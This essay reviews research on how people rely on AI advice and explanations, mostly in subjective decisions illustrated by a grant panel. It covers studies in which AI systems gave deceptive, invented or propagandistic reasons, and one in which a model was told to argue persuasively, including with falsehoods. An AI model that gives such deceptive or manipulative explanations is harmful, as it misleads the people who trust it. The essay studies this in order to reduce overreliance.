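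With reasons, 42% of passes changed in the subjective cases and 48% in the factual ones, nearly closing the gap. A hiring experiment by Fleiß and colleagues (2024), which Haduong and Smith also cite, fits this pattern. Explanations significantly increased reliance on AI in decisions about soft skills, such as diligence, but not in decisions about quantifiable skills, such as command of English.

The calculation from MIT Solve is at most suggestive, because nobody randomly assigned proposals to be rejected on one ground or the other. The AI's subjective rejections may just have been worse advice, which would be enough to make sensible people resist them. Three quarters of unaided screeners disagreed with those rejections.

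The older finding probably still holds for what people expect of an algorithm before it gives any advice. Some newer evidence on usefulness is consistent with it. Russell and colleagues found that Copilot made factual reading questions feel easier and more enjoyable, but people reported no benefit when they wrote about why a film or album mattered to them. However, we can no longer infer, if we ever could, that distrust of the adviser will protect people from overreliance on subjective tasks. Tamura and colleagues found that people's general trust in AI did not predict whether they reversed their moral judgments. People can doubt that a machine understands right and wrong and still find its argument hard to answer.

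### Why people follow explained advice

Reasons might change choices because they persuade people. They might also make the adviser look competent, which any fluent paragraph could do. Or the advice itself might change choices, with or without reasons, by giving people a way out of a hard decision. These causes can operate together, but they lead to different predictions.

If people respond to the content of explanations, some explanations should make them follow advice less. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders and used an AI's predictions of which borrowers would default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised borrowers who were women or not white, participants became more likely to override the recommendation that would have made the most profit. If the explanations had only signalled that the AI was competent, participants would have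 become less likely to override it. But participants whose own bonuses depended on repayment asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations, so explanations can't be relied on to deter people who would rather not read them.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later paper by the same team, also provides some evidence of persuasion from MIT Solve. Screeners agreed with the AI more often when its reasons were more persuasive and more consistent across the five criteria. Obvious problems in a proposal could also explain this link, because they would make a persuasive and consistent rejection easy to write, and people would tend to reject such a proposal anyway.

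The screening results don't fit the signal explanation well. If a rationale made GPT-4 look more competent, it should have increased agreement with every kind of recommendation. Agreement with passes was already at 88% and could not rise much further, but screeners still overrode about a fifth of the factual rejections, and adding reasons did not reduce that share. A narrower version of the explanation may still be right, in which people check a factual claim, such as whether a prototype exists, but rely on how expert the writing sounds when there is nothing to look up. The finding on trust from Tamura and colleagues is only weak evidence against this, because their questionnaire measured trust in AI in general, not in the adviser that people had just read.

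The case that people follow advice to escape a hard decision is strongest in the moral dilemmas, where Krügel and colleagues found that advice worked as well without an argument as with one. Tamura and colleagues found that people who had rated a dilemma as more difficult were more likely to reverse their judgment. That fits a wish to escape, but it also fits persuasion, because a decent argument can be enough to sway someone who is almost evenly torn.

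In the screening experiment, the AI's rationale may have convinced screeners that a project was weak, or it may have given them a reason to cite if anyone asked why they rejected it. These two effects may be hard to separate. Rejecting a stranger's health project as not good enough is uncomfortable, and the staff interviews suggest that screeners wanted a definite reason before they did it.

Lane and colleagues looked for evidence of this in mouse clicks. Among people who saw a subjective rejection without a rationale, those who clicked around the application more were more likely to reject it, compared with unaided screeners. They suggest that people without a rationale went looking for the problem, while people who had one could stop looking. But the association was in the same direction and only somewhat weaker for people who saw rationales (−0.12 versus −0.21, each with a standard error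 of 0.10), so the data don't establish that the two groups behaved differently.

Most likely, advice has a large effect even without reasons, and reasons add to it when they tell people something they didn't know or couldn't easily judge. This limits how much we can expect weak explanations to reduce overreliance. A panel member who votes for the workshop because GPT-4's figures convinced her might become more careful after seeing some bad figures. If she votes for it because she is tired of weighing teenagers' needs against widowers', she will probably follow the next recommendation too, even if she has seen poor reasons.

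## Kinds of weak explanation and their immediate effect

Poor reasons can make the panel member more careful only if she notices that they are poor. She can find a contradiction by reading the explanation closely, but she has to check the applications to find a false attendance figure. Researchers have added both flaws, and several others, to advice and recorded what people did with it.

The table has a funding version of each kind. The advice is always to fund the workshop, and only the reasons change.

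| Kind | Example | How a reader could find the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | "Fund the workshop, because it is the project that should get the grant." | By reading it |
| Unconnected to the system | The costing, word for word, from the system that ignored costs | Only by testing the system |
| Contradictory | "Fund the workshop, because it asks for less money. Each project asks for £12,000." | By comparing the two sentences |
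| Invalid | "A school has offered the workshop a free room, so the workshop will do more good than the lunch club." | By asking whether the conclusion follows |
| False | "For the same £12,000, the workshop would take 60 people and the lunch club 30." | By checking the applications |
| Overblown | "Forty young futures hang in the balance, and only the heartless would choose soup instead." | From the tone |

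The costing is weak only in its faithfulness. The other five are not cogent because their premises are missing, false or too weak to support their conclusions.

Researchers can check whether people noticed a flaw by seeing if they point it out when asked, or if they follow the advice less often than people who read a sound version of the same explanation. Either sign can appear without the other. For example, the panel member might spot the invented figure of 60 people and still vote for the workshop because she preferred it anyway.

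### Empty reasons

The belief that people will accept any reason comes largely from a photocopier experiment. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) had experimenters approach people who were about to use a copier and ask to go first with five pages. When the experimenters gave no reason, 60% agreed. When they said they were in a rush, 94% agreed. But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which applies to anyone using a copier. Langer and colleagues called such reasons "placebic".

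The result is more limited than its reputation suggests. When the experimenter had 20 pages instead of five, the empty reason made no difference. With or without it, 24% of people agreed, compared with 42% when the reason was being in a rush. The groups that heard the five-page request had only about 15 people each, so the gap between 60% and 93% is a difference of five people. Valerie Folkes, in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985), ran four similar studies and found that compliance depended on the kind of reason given, so people were evidently listening. Researchers still cite the original study without much caution. The blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) counted 1,514 citations, including unsceptical ones in recent marketing and management journals.

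In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues tested the idea with a prototype AI system that gave nutrition advice. Some participants saw real explanations, some saw none, and some saw placebic ones, which were phrased like justifications but contained no useful information. According to the summary in *Explanations considered harmful* (Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, 2024), the placebic explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. But the experiment had only 30 participants in three groups, so it could easily have missed a real difference. It also measured trust, so it can't show whether people would have followed the advice.

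People can reasonably grant or refuse a stranger's request to go first at the photocopier, so that result doesn't depend on there being a right answer. The size of the favour seems to be what matters. A £12,000 grant is more like the 20-page request than the five-page one, so an empty reason should add little to the AI's recommendation when the panel member is paying attention. It might add more late in the evening, when she has read 40 applications and wants to finish.

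### Plausible reasons that the system never used

In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) wanted a task that people would decide by taste but that researchers could still score, so they chose the Eurovision Song Contest. Eighty people each judged whether ten old entries had finished first or last, based on the lyrics and a 20-second clip. The participants then saw predictions from an AI called ABBA-cadabra and could change their answers.

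ABBA-cadabra was a fictitious system. The researchers derived its predictions from each participant's own answers, so that it would be right half the time and often disagree with the participant. For half the participants, they also picked a line of the lyrics at random for each prediction and had ChatGPT write a reason based on it. They called these "bogus explanations", meaning plausible explanations unrelated to how the system works.

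The bogus reasons made no detectable difference to people's choices. When the AI disagreed with them, participants in both groups switched to its answer 8% of the time. Ten of the 40 people who saw no reasons switched at least once, as did seven of the 40 who saw reasons. Trust was slightly higher among those who saw reasons (a median of −0.22, against −0.55, on a scale from −2 to 2), but only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire.

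The researchers told participants that the AI knew only the artist, the country and the lyrics, yet some of the explanations praised the singer's delivery or the upbeat tempo. No participant pointed out this discrepancy. Of the 23 people who answered questions about the reasons, most found them at least somewhat plausible. Five thought the AI had too little information to predict well, and one noticed that different explanations contradicted each other. When asked what the AI had based its predictions on, one person mentioned the melody and another the instruments.

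In the funding case, a system would make the same slip if it had read only the written applications but wrote "the organiser spoke with real conviction". The panel member could catch it if she remembered what the system had access to.

People will probably miss unfaithful reasons on other subjective tasks, as they did here. Whether a system used a reason is a fact about the system, so knowing which songs won would not have helped anyone discover it. The low rate of switching to the AI's answer is less likely to carry over, because participants had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, and most people trust their own judgment of whether a Eurovision song is bad. The analysts in the judgment-calls trial, who usually heard the agent's view first, followed it far more often.

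### How much of an explanation people read

Participants may also miss flaws because they don't read far enough to find them. The same researchers ran into this problem in a later experiment with genuine explanations, reported in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025). In that experiment, 283 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. Most also saw coloured highlights, a bar chart or a paragraph of text showing which facts about the student had influenced the AI.

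Participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases. To test attention, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation to choose the plainly wrong option. Of the people who saw it, 87% failed the test.

This doesn't mean they were careless. The test was in the easiest case of the set, and the AI had just agreed with every participant's first answer, so they had little reason to read on. Across all the cases, people took about half as long over their final decision when the AI agreed with them. Decisions made in under two seconds were also right more often than those that took more than 20 seconds (75.1% versus 66.8%), probably because the harder cases took longer.

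More worryingly, people were persuaded without becoming more selective. Among participants with no experience of AI, the odds of switching to the AI's answer were about 6.5 times as high with a paragraph of text as with the suggestion alone, though this estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 2 to 22). These participants switched in 76.7% of the cases where the AI was right and they were wrong, and in 73.3% of the cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. The highlights contained the same information but had no measurable effect on switching, so the difference must be due to the presentation.

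People skim an AI's explanation when it agrees with them, even on tasks with no right answer. A panel member who already prefers the workshop will barely check the case for it and could miss an invented figure. She is more likely to find the flaw in a weak argument for the lunch club. This is a problem for research on weak explanations in subjective tasks, because people may read most closely the arguments they already want to reject.

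### Contradictions

Contradictions are among the few flaws that readers can find without outside knowledge, and some readers do find them. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 308 participants each answered eight difficult questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta. Theta's answer was either right or wrong, came with or without an explanation, and came with or without links to sources. Every participant saw all eight combinations.

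ChatGPT had written the explanations, and 3 of the 12 that supported wrong answers turned out to contradict themselves. One question was whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Theta answered yes, but its explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes the share about half.

People accepted Theta's wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% of the time when it contradicted itself (p = 0.002). Nineteen participants wrote afterwards that they had disagreed with Theta because of contradictions. Still, participants rated the contradictory explanations 5.13 out of 7 on average for how well they justified the answer, compared with 5.59 for consistent ones. Many people seem to have missed the contradictions, even though they fit in a single paragraph.

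Kim and colleagues did not add the contradictions deliberately, so the contradictions appeared only in three particular questions, which may have been easier to get right for other reasons. Because no explanation for a right answer contradicted itself, the experiment can't show whether a contradiction makes people reject only bad advice or any advice it accompanies.

The effect will probably be smaller on subjective tasks, because Theta's contradictions revealed the right answer. Another question was whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. Theta chose skin, but its explanation gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs, so an attentive reader could copy the right answer from the explanation. By contrast, a contradiction in the case for the workshop only removes one reason for choosing it. The panel member may have other reasons, and the contradiction doesn't show that the lunch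 club is better.

Contradictions between values may also be harder to recognise than contradictions between numbers. For example, the AI might prefer the workshop because reaching more people matters most, then dismiss the lunch club's plan to expand because the number of people reached isn't all that matters. Some readers would mistake this for a balanced view.

### Invalid and deceptive reasons

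An explanation can be consistent and still fail to support its conclusion. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested whether people notice. They asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines each, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw an AI's verdict, sometimes wrong, and could revise their answer. About half saw the verdict alone. The rest also saw a reason supporting the verdict, whether it was right or wrong, written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

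A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Deceptive reasons increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. As in the screening of health ventures, most of the effect came from the advice rather than the argument.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They had not planned this comparison, and it disadvantages honest explanations. Someone who rates a false headline at 1.5 can lower that rating by only half a point when the AI correctly calls it false, but can raise it by most of the scale when the AI calls it true.

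Danry and colleagues then checked whether each explanation was logically valid, meaning that its verdict would follow if its reasons were true. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid (p = 0.02). The researchers conclude that people can detect bad logic, and recommend teaching this skill.

The results for true headlines make this less convincing. There the AI argued that a true headline was false, so anyone who noticed the bad logic should have believed the headline more. The estimate is instead negative (−0.31), though not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Both estimates would fit if an odd explanation just made people a little more doubtful of the headline, whether the AI called it true or false.

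Participants who scored well on a test of resisting tempting first answers were not measurably better at resisting deception, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation. An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (2024), also included about 600 people who judged trivia. But one of its printed examples treats "the black box in a plane is black" as true and labels the correct explanation, that the box is bright orange, as deceptive, so the headline results are safer evidence than the trivia results.

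Deceptive facts should work at least as well on subjective tasks as on factual ones. If the AI invents 20 extra places at the workshop, the panel member will find the lie as hard to spot as someone reading about a false headline would. She also won't later discover that the workshop was the "wrong" choice and trace the mistake back to the lie.

Invalid logic will probably be harder to notice. Arguments about what to do nearly always leave a value premise unstated, and readers are used to filling it in. For example, "A school has offered the workshop a free room, so the workshop will do more good" doesn't follow as it stands. But a generous reader will reason that the organisers can now spend the rent money on tools, and may believe that the AI made this argument.

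### False reasons for good advice

When both the advice and the reasons are bad, it is hard to tell which of them people are rejecting. *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using an AI that was always right. In four groups of 40, 160 participants classified buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. One group had no help, and the other three saw the AI's answer either alone, with correct reasons, or with incorrect reasons.

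GPT-4o wrote the incorrect reasons by describing features of one of the other styles. The researchers avoided errors that participants could have spotted by looking at the photograph. However, participants could click a button to read a description of each style, which would reveal an error.

People identified 60.8% of the buildings correctly without help and 87.9% with the AI's answer alone. Accuracy was 92.5% when the AI also gave correct reasons and 86.0% when it gave incorrect ones. This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.021), so the errors did influence some decisions. People who saw incorrect reasons followed the advice a little less, but they apparently trusted the AI about as much. They rated their trust at 47% of the maximum, compared with 49% for those who saw correct reasons and 45% for those who saw none.

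Cabitza and colleagues found a similar mismatch. They gave 22 master's students 19 logic puzzles and a simulated version of ChatGPT. Thirteen of its answers were right, but six of those came with misleading reasons. In one puzzle about finding the odd word out, the AI correctly removed "flowers" but explained that the remaining words were colours, when the link between them was that each named a flower.

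The students did worse on the six puzzles with misleading reasons than on the seven with sound ones, even though the AI gave them the right answer every time. Their confidence did not fall measurably, so Cabitza and colleagues infer that they hadn't realised the reasons were misleading. That is hard to reconcile with the drop in accuracy, because students who accepted a misleading reason should also have accepted the right answer it supported. A simpler possibility is that the six puzzles were harder. The experiment can't rule this out, because each puzzle came with only one kind of reason.

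The architecture result is more useful for subjective tasks. Because the AI was always right, each group's accuracy is also its rate of agreement with the AI, which can be measured without an answer key. The panel member can also compare the AI's figures with the applications, just as participants could compare its reasons with the descriptions of each style. But participants who rejected the AI's answer because of a false reason got the building wrong, whereas if she rejects the workshop because the AI invented 20 places, she has a reasonable ground for doing so and may end up with an equally good project.

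### Overblown reasons

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o. One group saw only the prediction, while the other three also saw an explanation, which was neutral for one group, in "a persuasive style" for another, and in "a propaganda and logical fallacies style" for the third.

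The propaganda was not subtle. GPT-4o wrote that one woman wielded her degree "like a sword of triumph" and called doubts about one student "a baseless attack" on the student's potential. The researchers wanted to vary persuasiveness, but by asking for fallacies they also made the arguments worse, so the experiment tested both persuasiveness and argument quality.

Accuracy was about the same in all four groups, but reliance differed. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03), and the mildly persuasive version came close to a significant increase. The propaganda produced no clear increase, and people took longest to decide after reading it. They seem to have noticed something wrong with it, although Marusich and colleagues did not show that people relied on the propaganda less than on the neutral text.

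The neutral explanations arguably did more harm, because they gave readers no reason to be wary. In an exploratory analysis, explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. People were better at telling right predictions from wrong ones without explanations.

Two features of the experiment could make people more resistant to propaganda than they would be on a funding panel. First, participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, so they could discover within a few rounds that grand language was no guide to accuracy. A panel member gets no such feedback. Second, florid praise of a stranger's income is absurd, but applicants regularly make emotional appeals on behalf of teenagers, and a panel member may consider the emotion a proper part of the case.

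### Weak reasons compared with no reasons

When people do react to a weak explanation, they seem to fall back on the advice alone. Two of the experiments allow a direct comparison:

| How often people gave the AI's answer | No reasons | Sound or consistent reasons | Weak reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, wrong answers, contradictory reasons | 73.2% | 83.3% | 69.7% |
| Spitzer and colleagues, right answers, incorrect reasons | 87.9% | 92.5% | 86.0% |

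The 73.2% is the average of Kim and colleagues' results with and without links to sources. In both experiments, better reasons made the advice more influential, but the difference between weak reasons and none was small enough to be chance. The other results are compatible with this. Danry and colleagues found no sign that invalid reasons made false headlines more believable than a bare verdict did, and in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues the propaganda had no clear advantage over a bare prediction.

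None of these experiments was designed to show that weak explanations and no explanations have the same effect, and larger experiments might find a difference. But the pattern makes sense if people treat a flawed argument as if no argument had been given. A panel member who spots the contradiction about the £12,000 still knows that the AI recommends the workshop. She would rely on that recommendation less than on an unexplained one only if she took the contradiction as evidence against the AI as well as against its argument.

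## Whether seeing weak explanations lowers later reliance

A panel member who catches the AI contradicting itself about the £12,000 may still take no more care with its next recommendation. Exposure, which means showing people weak explanations before researchers measure their reliance, can reduce overreliance only if many people apply the lesson to later advice. No published experiment seems to have tested this on a subjective task. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) comes closest to a direct test, but it used questions with right answers. It found that trust fell only from 4.9 to 4.5 on a seven-point scale over a run of mostly misleading explanations, with little carry-over from one question to the next.

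Other researchers have shown people an AI's mistakes, had a consistently wrong chatbot argue with them, or warned them about AI's weaknesses, and then measured how they treated later output. People mostly became warier when they had a clear sign that the earlier output was bad. A weak explanation on a subjective task often provides no such sign.

### Distrust and discernment

If reliance falls after people see weak explanations, they may have become better at judging the AI's reasons, or they may be listening to it less. Suppose panel members choose between pairs of good projects, and the AI favors one at random. An explanation counts as strong if it is cogent and weak otherwise. The flip rates below are invented.

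| | Strong explanations | Weak explanations | Difference (discernment) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before exposure | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| After exposure, if people become distrustful | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| After exposure, if people become discerning | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.415 |

The distrustful panel follows all advice less often but is no more sensitive to the quality of the reasons than before. The discerning panel still follows well-argued advice almost as often, but badly argued advice now has half its former effect. A researcher who reported only the average flip rate would conclude that exposure had worked better on the distrustful panel.

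The difference between the two flip rates can also be misleading. Suppose exposure makes a third of the panel ignore the AI, while everyone else responds as before. The flip rates drop to 0.40 and 0.33, and discernment appears to fall from 0.10 to 0.07, although nobody has become worse at judging reasons. Researchers therefore need to report both flip rates as well as the difference.

Distrust isn't always harmful, because a panel that ignores the AI when both projects are good still funds equally good projects and makes more of the decision itself. But the same people will also ask the AI about matters of fact, where ignoring good advice leaves them worse off. Discernment offers only limited protection. With a flip rate of 0.58 for strong explanations, an AI that can write a strong case for either project has almost as much influence over the discerning panel as it had before.

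### Watching an adviser fail

The simplest reason to expect weak explanations to lower later reliance is that people update their view of the adviser's competence. An AI that reasons badly about one grant may well reason badly about the next. People do update their view when they see outright errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams and earn $0.50 for each success. Bids averaged $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

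A risk-neutral person who expected the tool to keep its success rate would bid $0.45 after one error and $0.25 after five, a drop of 20 cents. Actual bids fell by 6 cents. They were furthest from this benchmark when the tool had failed only once, so people's main mistake may have been to undervalue a good tool. However, participants had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves, and some may have bid low because they doubted their own ability.

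Bids averaged $0.23 when the tool got simple diagrams wrong and $0.25 when it got complex ones wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. If people respond to weak explanations as they did to these errors, an obvious contradiction may lower later reliance no more than a subtle one, provided they notice both.

In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues named the harsher form of this reaction algorithm aversion. As Anthis and colleagues summarise, people stop using simple algorithms after seeing even minor mistakes, and they penalise an algorithm more than they would a human adviser. This reaction shows distrust but not discernment, because one mistake is weak evidence about whether the next piece of advice is good. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found a similar effect from one prediction to the next. Trust generally grew as people saw that the AI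 was accurate. But when someone trusted the AI and it did worse than they would have done alone, their trust fell on the next task, and their own performance suffered.

An AI's early mistakes may reduce reliance more than its later ones. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, cite two experiments, from 2021 and 2023, in which people who saw an AI fail at the start became less inclined to follow it. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, tested the effect of order directly. Of the studies on errors, theirs also comes closest to testing exposure to weak explanations, because participants examined poor explanations as well as wrong advice.

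Their 234 participants judged ten hotel reviews before a training stage and ten after it, each in two steps, as in the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues. The AI always highlighted the words that had influenced its verdict. During training, three of the four groups "debugged" the AI on eight reviews. They corrected the highlights, said whether the verdict was right, and then learned what they had missed. Half of the verdicts were wrong, and half of the explanations were uninformative. The fourth group judged the same eight reviews in the ordinary way, without feedback.

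He et al. hoped that debugging would help people see when to rely on the AI, but the accuracy of the people who did it fell from 67% to 63%. When they initially disagreed with the AI, they became less likely to switch to its advice if it was right (30%, down from 38%), but not if it was wrong (39%, up from 36%). The figures for wrong advice are unreliable because the AI gave only two wrong verdicts in each set of ten reviews, but there is no sign that debugging helped people tell right advice from wrong.

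The training may have given people too low an opinion of the AI. The AI was right 80% of the time in the main task but only 50% of the time during debugging, a rate He and colleagues chose to encourage a critical attitude. People who saw the worst cases first had the largest drop in how often they switched to correct advice, from 43% to 29%. This fits the idea that bad first impressions last, but the differences between the orders were not statistically significant.

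Debugging may not have caused the decline. When He and colleagues compared the changes in all four groups, including the one that did no debugging, they found no significant difference. The session lasted 51 minutes on average, so people may have become tired. The study is weak evidence against showing people an AI's faults too early, though it is often treated as a warning against doing so.

### Bad arguments without feedback

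In both the diagram and the debugging studies, participants found out which outputs were bad. The panel member will usually get no such help.

In the first two experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, the model was always right, always wrong, or right half the time. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student, and the researchers recorded whether the student switched to the model's answer. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment but not in the second.

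Across all the experiments, people who got feedback followed an adviser with a perfect record 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Jones and colleagues conclude that the two advisers were equally persuasive when people had no feedback.

The design strengthens this result because students could tell a good adviser from a bad one only by its arguments. They received no feedback, and on the first four questions, where the student had felt sure of the answer, both advisers agreed with the student twice and disagreed twice. The bad adviser argued for a wrong answer all four times, so each argument must have contained a flaw, yet the students who heard those arguments were no warier afterward.

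Feedback helped mainly by teaching people how much to trust the adviser. In the first experiment, arguments for false answers persuaded students 82% of the time and arguments for true answers 76% of the time, which was not a significant difference. When the adviser had always been right before, students accepted its false answers 96% of the time. Even an adviser that had been wrong on all four earlier questions persuaded 61% of students on the fifth, although they had been especially unsure about that question. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of students would have switched by chance.

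Distrust could make people more discerning if they read more critically once they doubt the source. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes giving people supporting explanations when their trust is low, partly because they might then examine them more critically. Jones and colleagues also predicted that students would think harder about the claims of an adviser with a poor record, and so be better at telling its true claims from its false ones. Their results did not support this, and in one comparison between the always-wrong and always-right advisers, the effect was significantly in the opposite direction.

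These experiments don't rule out the possibility that seeing weak explanations lowers later reliance, because the bad arguments were not obviously bad. Jones and colleagues had told the model to be as persuasive as possible, and to say false things if necessary. A contradiction or obvious propaganda might make people warier. But four conversations with an adviser that was always wrong did not have that effect, which counts against the idea that reading poor reasons is enough by itself.

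### Learning to recognise flaws

Seeing weak explanations might also reduce overreliance by teaching people to recognize bad reasoning. Someone who has seen the AI inflate one attendance figure may check the next one. This would make people more discerning, since it gives them no reason to reject sound explanations.

Lessons on AI's weaknesses are meant to reduce overreliance, though they usually describe the flaws instead of letting people discover them. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 19 Estonian school students a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well, with screenshots of its errors. Another 17 students read only a general introduction. Both groups then solved eight mathematical puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong.

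| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General introduction | 80.9% | 55.9% | 25.0 points |
| Full lesson | 63.2% | 48.7% | 14.5 points |

The lesson made students reject more of ChatGPT's right answers (p = 0.025), but it had no clear effect on how often they accepted wrong ones. These results suggest that students became more distrustful and, if anything, worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. A study of 36 people can't show that such lessons generally backfire, and Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which short texts reduced overreliance. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a literacy lesson improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task.

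Whether people can check the advice may explain some of the disagreement. In three experiments with 616 people, Vicente and Matute used a task in which checking was easy. Participants diagnosed a fictional disease by judging whether tissue samples contained more dark or light cells. Those who worked with an AI got systematically wrong advice on some samples. Warnings about AI error made people less likely to follow the wrong advice, and less likely to repeat the AI's bias when they later worked alone. In the first experiment, telling people the AI was wrong 20% of the time worked better than telling them it was right 80% of the time.

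The warning only had to make people look at the sample, because they already knew what to look for. Even so, in the third experiment, people with AI advice made more errors than people without it. Warnings may help less on harder tasks. TRR 318, a German research centre, summarises two image-classification experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which the AI's advice declined in quality partway through. Telling participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

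A panel member who has learned to expect invented figures can compare the AI's numbers with the applications, much as Vicente and Matute's participants could look at the cells. But if the AI dismisses the lunch club because "companionship is not a priority", she has nothing to compare that reason with. She would have to recognise that the AI has made a value judgment without defending it, and she won't learn to do that from seeing a few bad attendance figures.

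### A weakened dose

The psychologist William McGuire's inoculation theory (1961) is another reason to hope that seeing weak explanations lowers later reliance. It compares persuasion to infection and holds that people who meet a weak version of an argument develop defences against stronger versions. According to Komissarov's *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), people have to feel that their view is vulnerable to attack (the threat) and work out or learn the answers to the attack in advance (the refutation). The theory has decent support for persuasion by humans. A 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, and resistance also spread to arguments the treatment had not covered.

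An inoculation for the funding panel might show a member the claim that the workshop would take 60 people, point out that the application says 40, and warn her that the next recommendation may contain similar made-up claims. Showing her weak explanations alone would leave out most of this. If she misses the invented figure, she feels no threat and doesn't refute the claim, so she has only read another argument for the workshop.

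Komissarov argues that people need to experience AI's failures for themselves because warnings alone don't prepare them. This would help explain the disappointing result of Puppart and Aru's lesson. But Komissarov acknowledges nobody has tested the theory on AI in this way, and he supports it mainly with informal observations from teaching. He also points out that McGuire's method protects a view someone already holds, whereas AI users need to learn a new skill, judging when to trust the system. A panel member who has not yet compared the projects has no view for the method to protect.

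Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested an inoculation that discredits the source in advance, in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. In two experiments with 1,223 US adults, most participants read a misleading article in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and high earners eventually benefit everyone. ChatGPT produced the material and the researchers edited it. Participants then rated how far they agreed with statements about economic policy. Economic policy involves values as well as facts, so this is probably the closest of these studies to a subjective task.

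Before the article, some participants read a passage explaining that AI-generated text can be biased or false. In both experiments, the passage lowered their trust in AI-generated information in general but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their opinions.

In the second experiment, the warning told readers that AI tools can invent statistics and attribute them to experts. The article then used this trick, citing an invented professor who had supposedly presented evidence at an invented conference of a 30% increase in innovation. The warning may have helped a little (0.25 standard deviations, p = 0.07). A note after the article listed some criticisms of the theory and said that fact-checkers had found the article's arguments misleading. The note had a clearer effect (0.36 standard deviations, p = 0.008), although the two effects did not differ significantly. Only people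 who got both the warning and the note had opinions statistically indistinguishable from those of people who had never read the misleading claims.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that forewarned readers were more sceptical but didn't know enough economics to find the article's flaws. Readers may also have paid little attention to the source. The article was about as persuasive under ChatGPT's name as under a human author's, so discrediting ChatGPT may have done very little to reduce the article's influence.

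A more direct hint about exposure is that reading the misleading article, with or without the corrective note, did not measurably lower their participants' trust in AI-generated information. People can evidently learn that one AI-generated text is bad without thinking less of AI-generated text in general. That is reasonable after a single article, but it means a brief exposure might have no effect.

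### Why later explanations may escape

Even if people learn something from weak explanations, it may not help them judge later ones. A panel member who has learned to look for contradictions will find none in a polished argument that relies on an invented attendance figure, and she may take its consistency as evidence that it is sound. Seeing crude flaws could therefore leave people more vulnerable to subtle ones, which fluent models are more likely to produce.

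Weak explanations may also make later ones look better by comparison, as Kumar and colleagues suspected in their rating study. After reading five incoherent arguments, the panel member may find the costing excellent. If the flip rate for the costing rose from 0.60 to 0.70 while the rate for weak explanations stayed at 0.50, discernment, the gap between the two rates, would double from 0.10 to 0.20, but the AI would have more influence than before.

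Spitzer and colleagues found that participants who saw incorrect reasons alongside correct answers picked up flawed ways of reasoning and then performed worse without the AI. On a subjective task, people might instead adopt the standard the explanations use. A panel member who reads several arguments based only on cost per head may start to judge projects that way herself, even if she notices that some of the sums are wrong. Pointing out the flaw immediately would reduce this risk, but any benefit might then come from the correction rather than the weak explanation.

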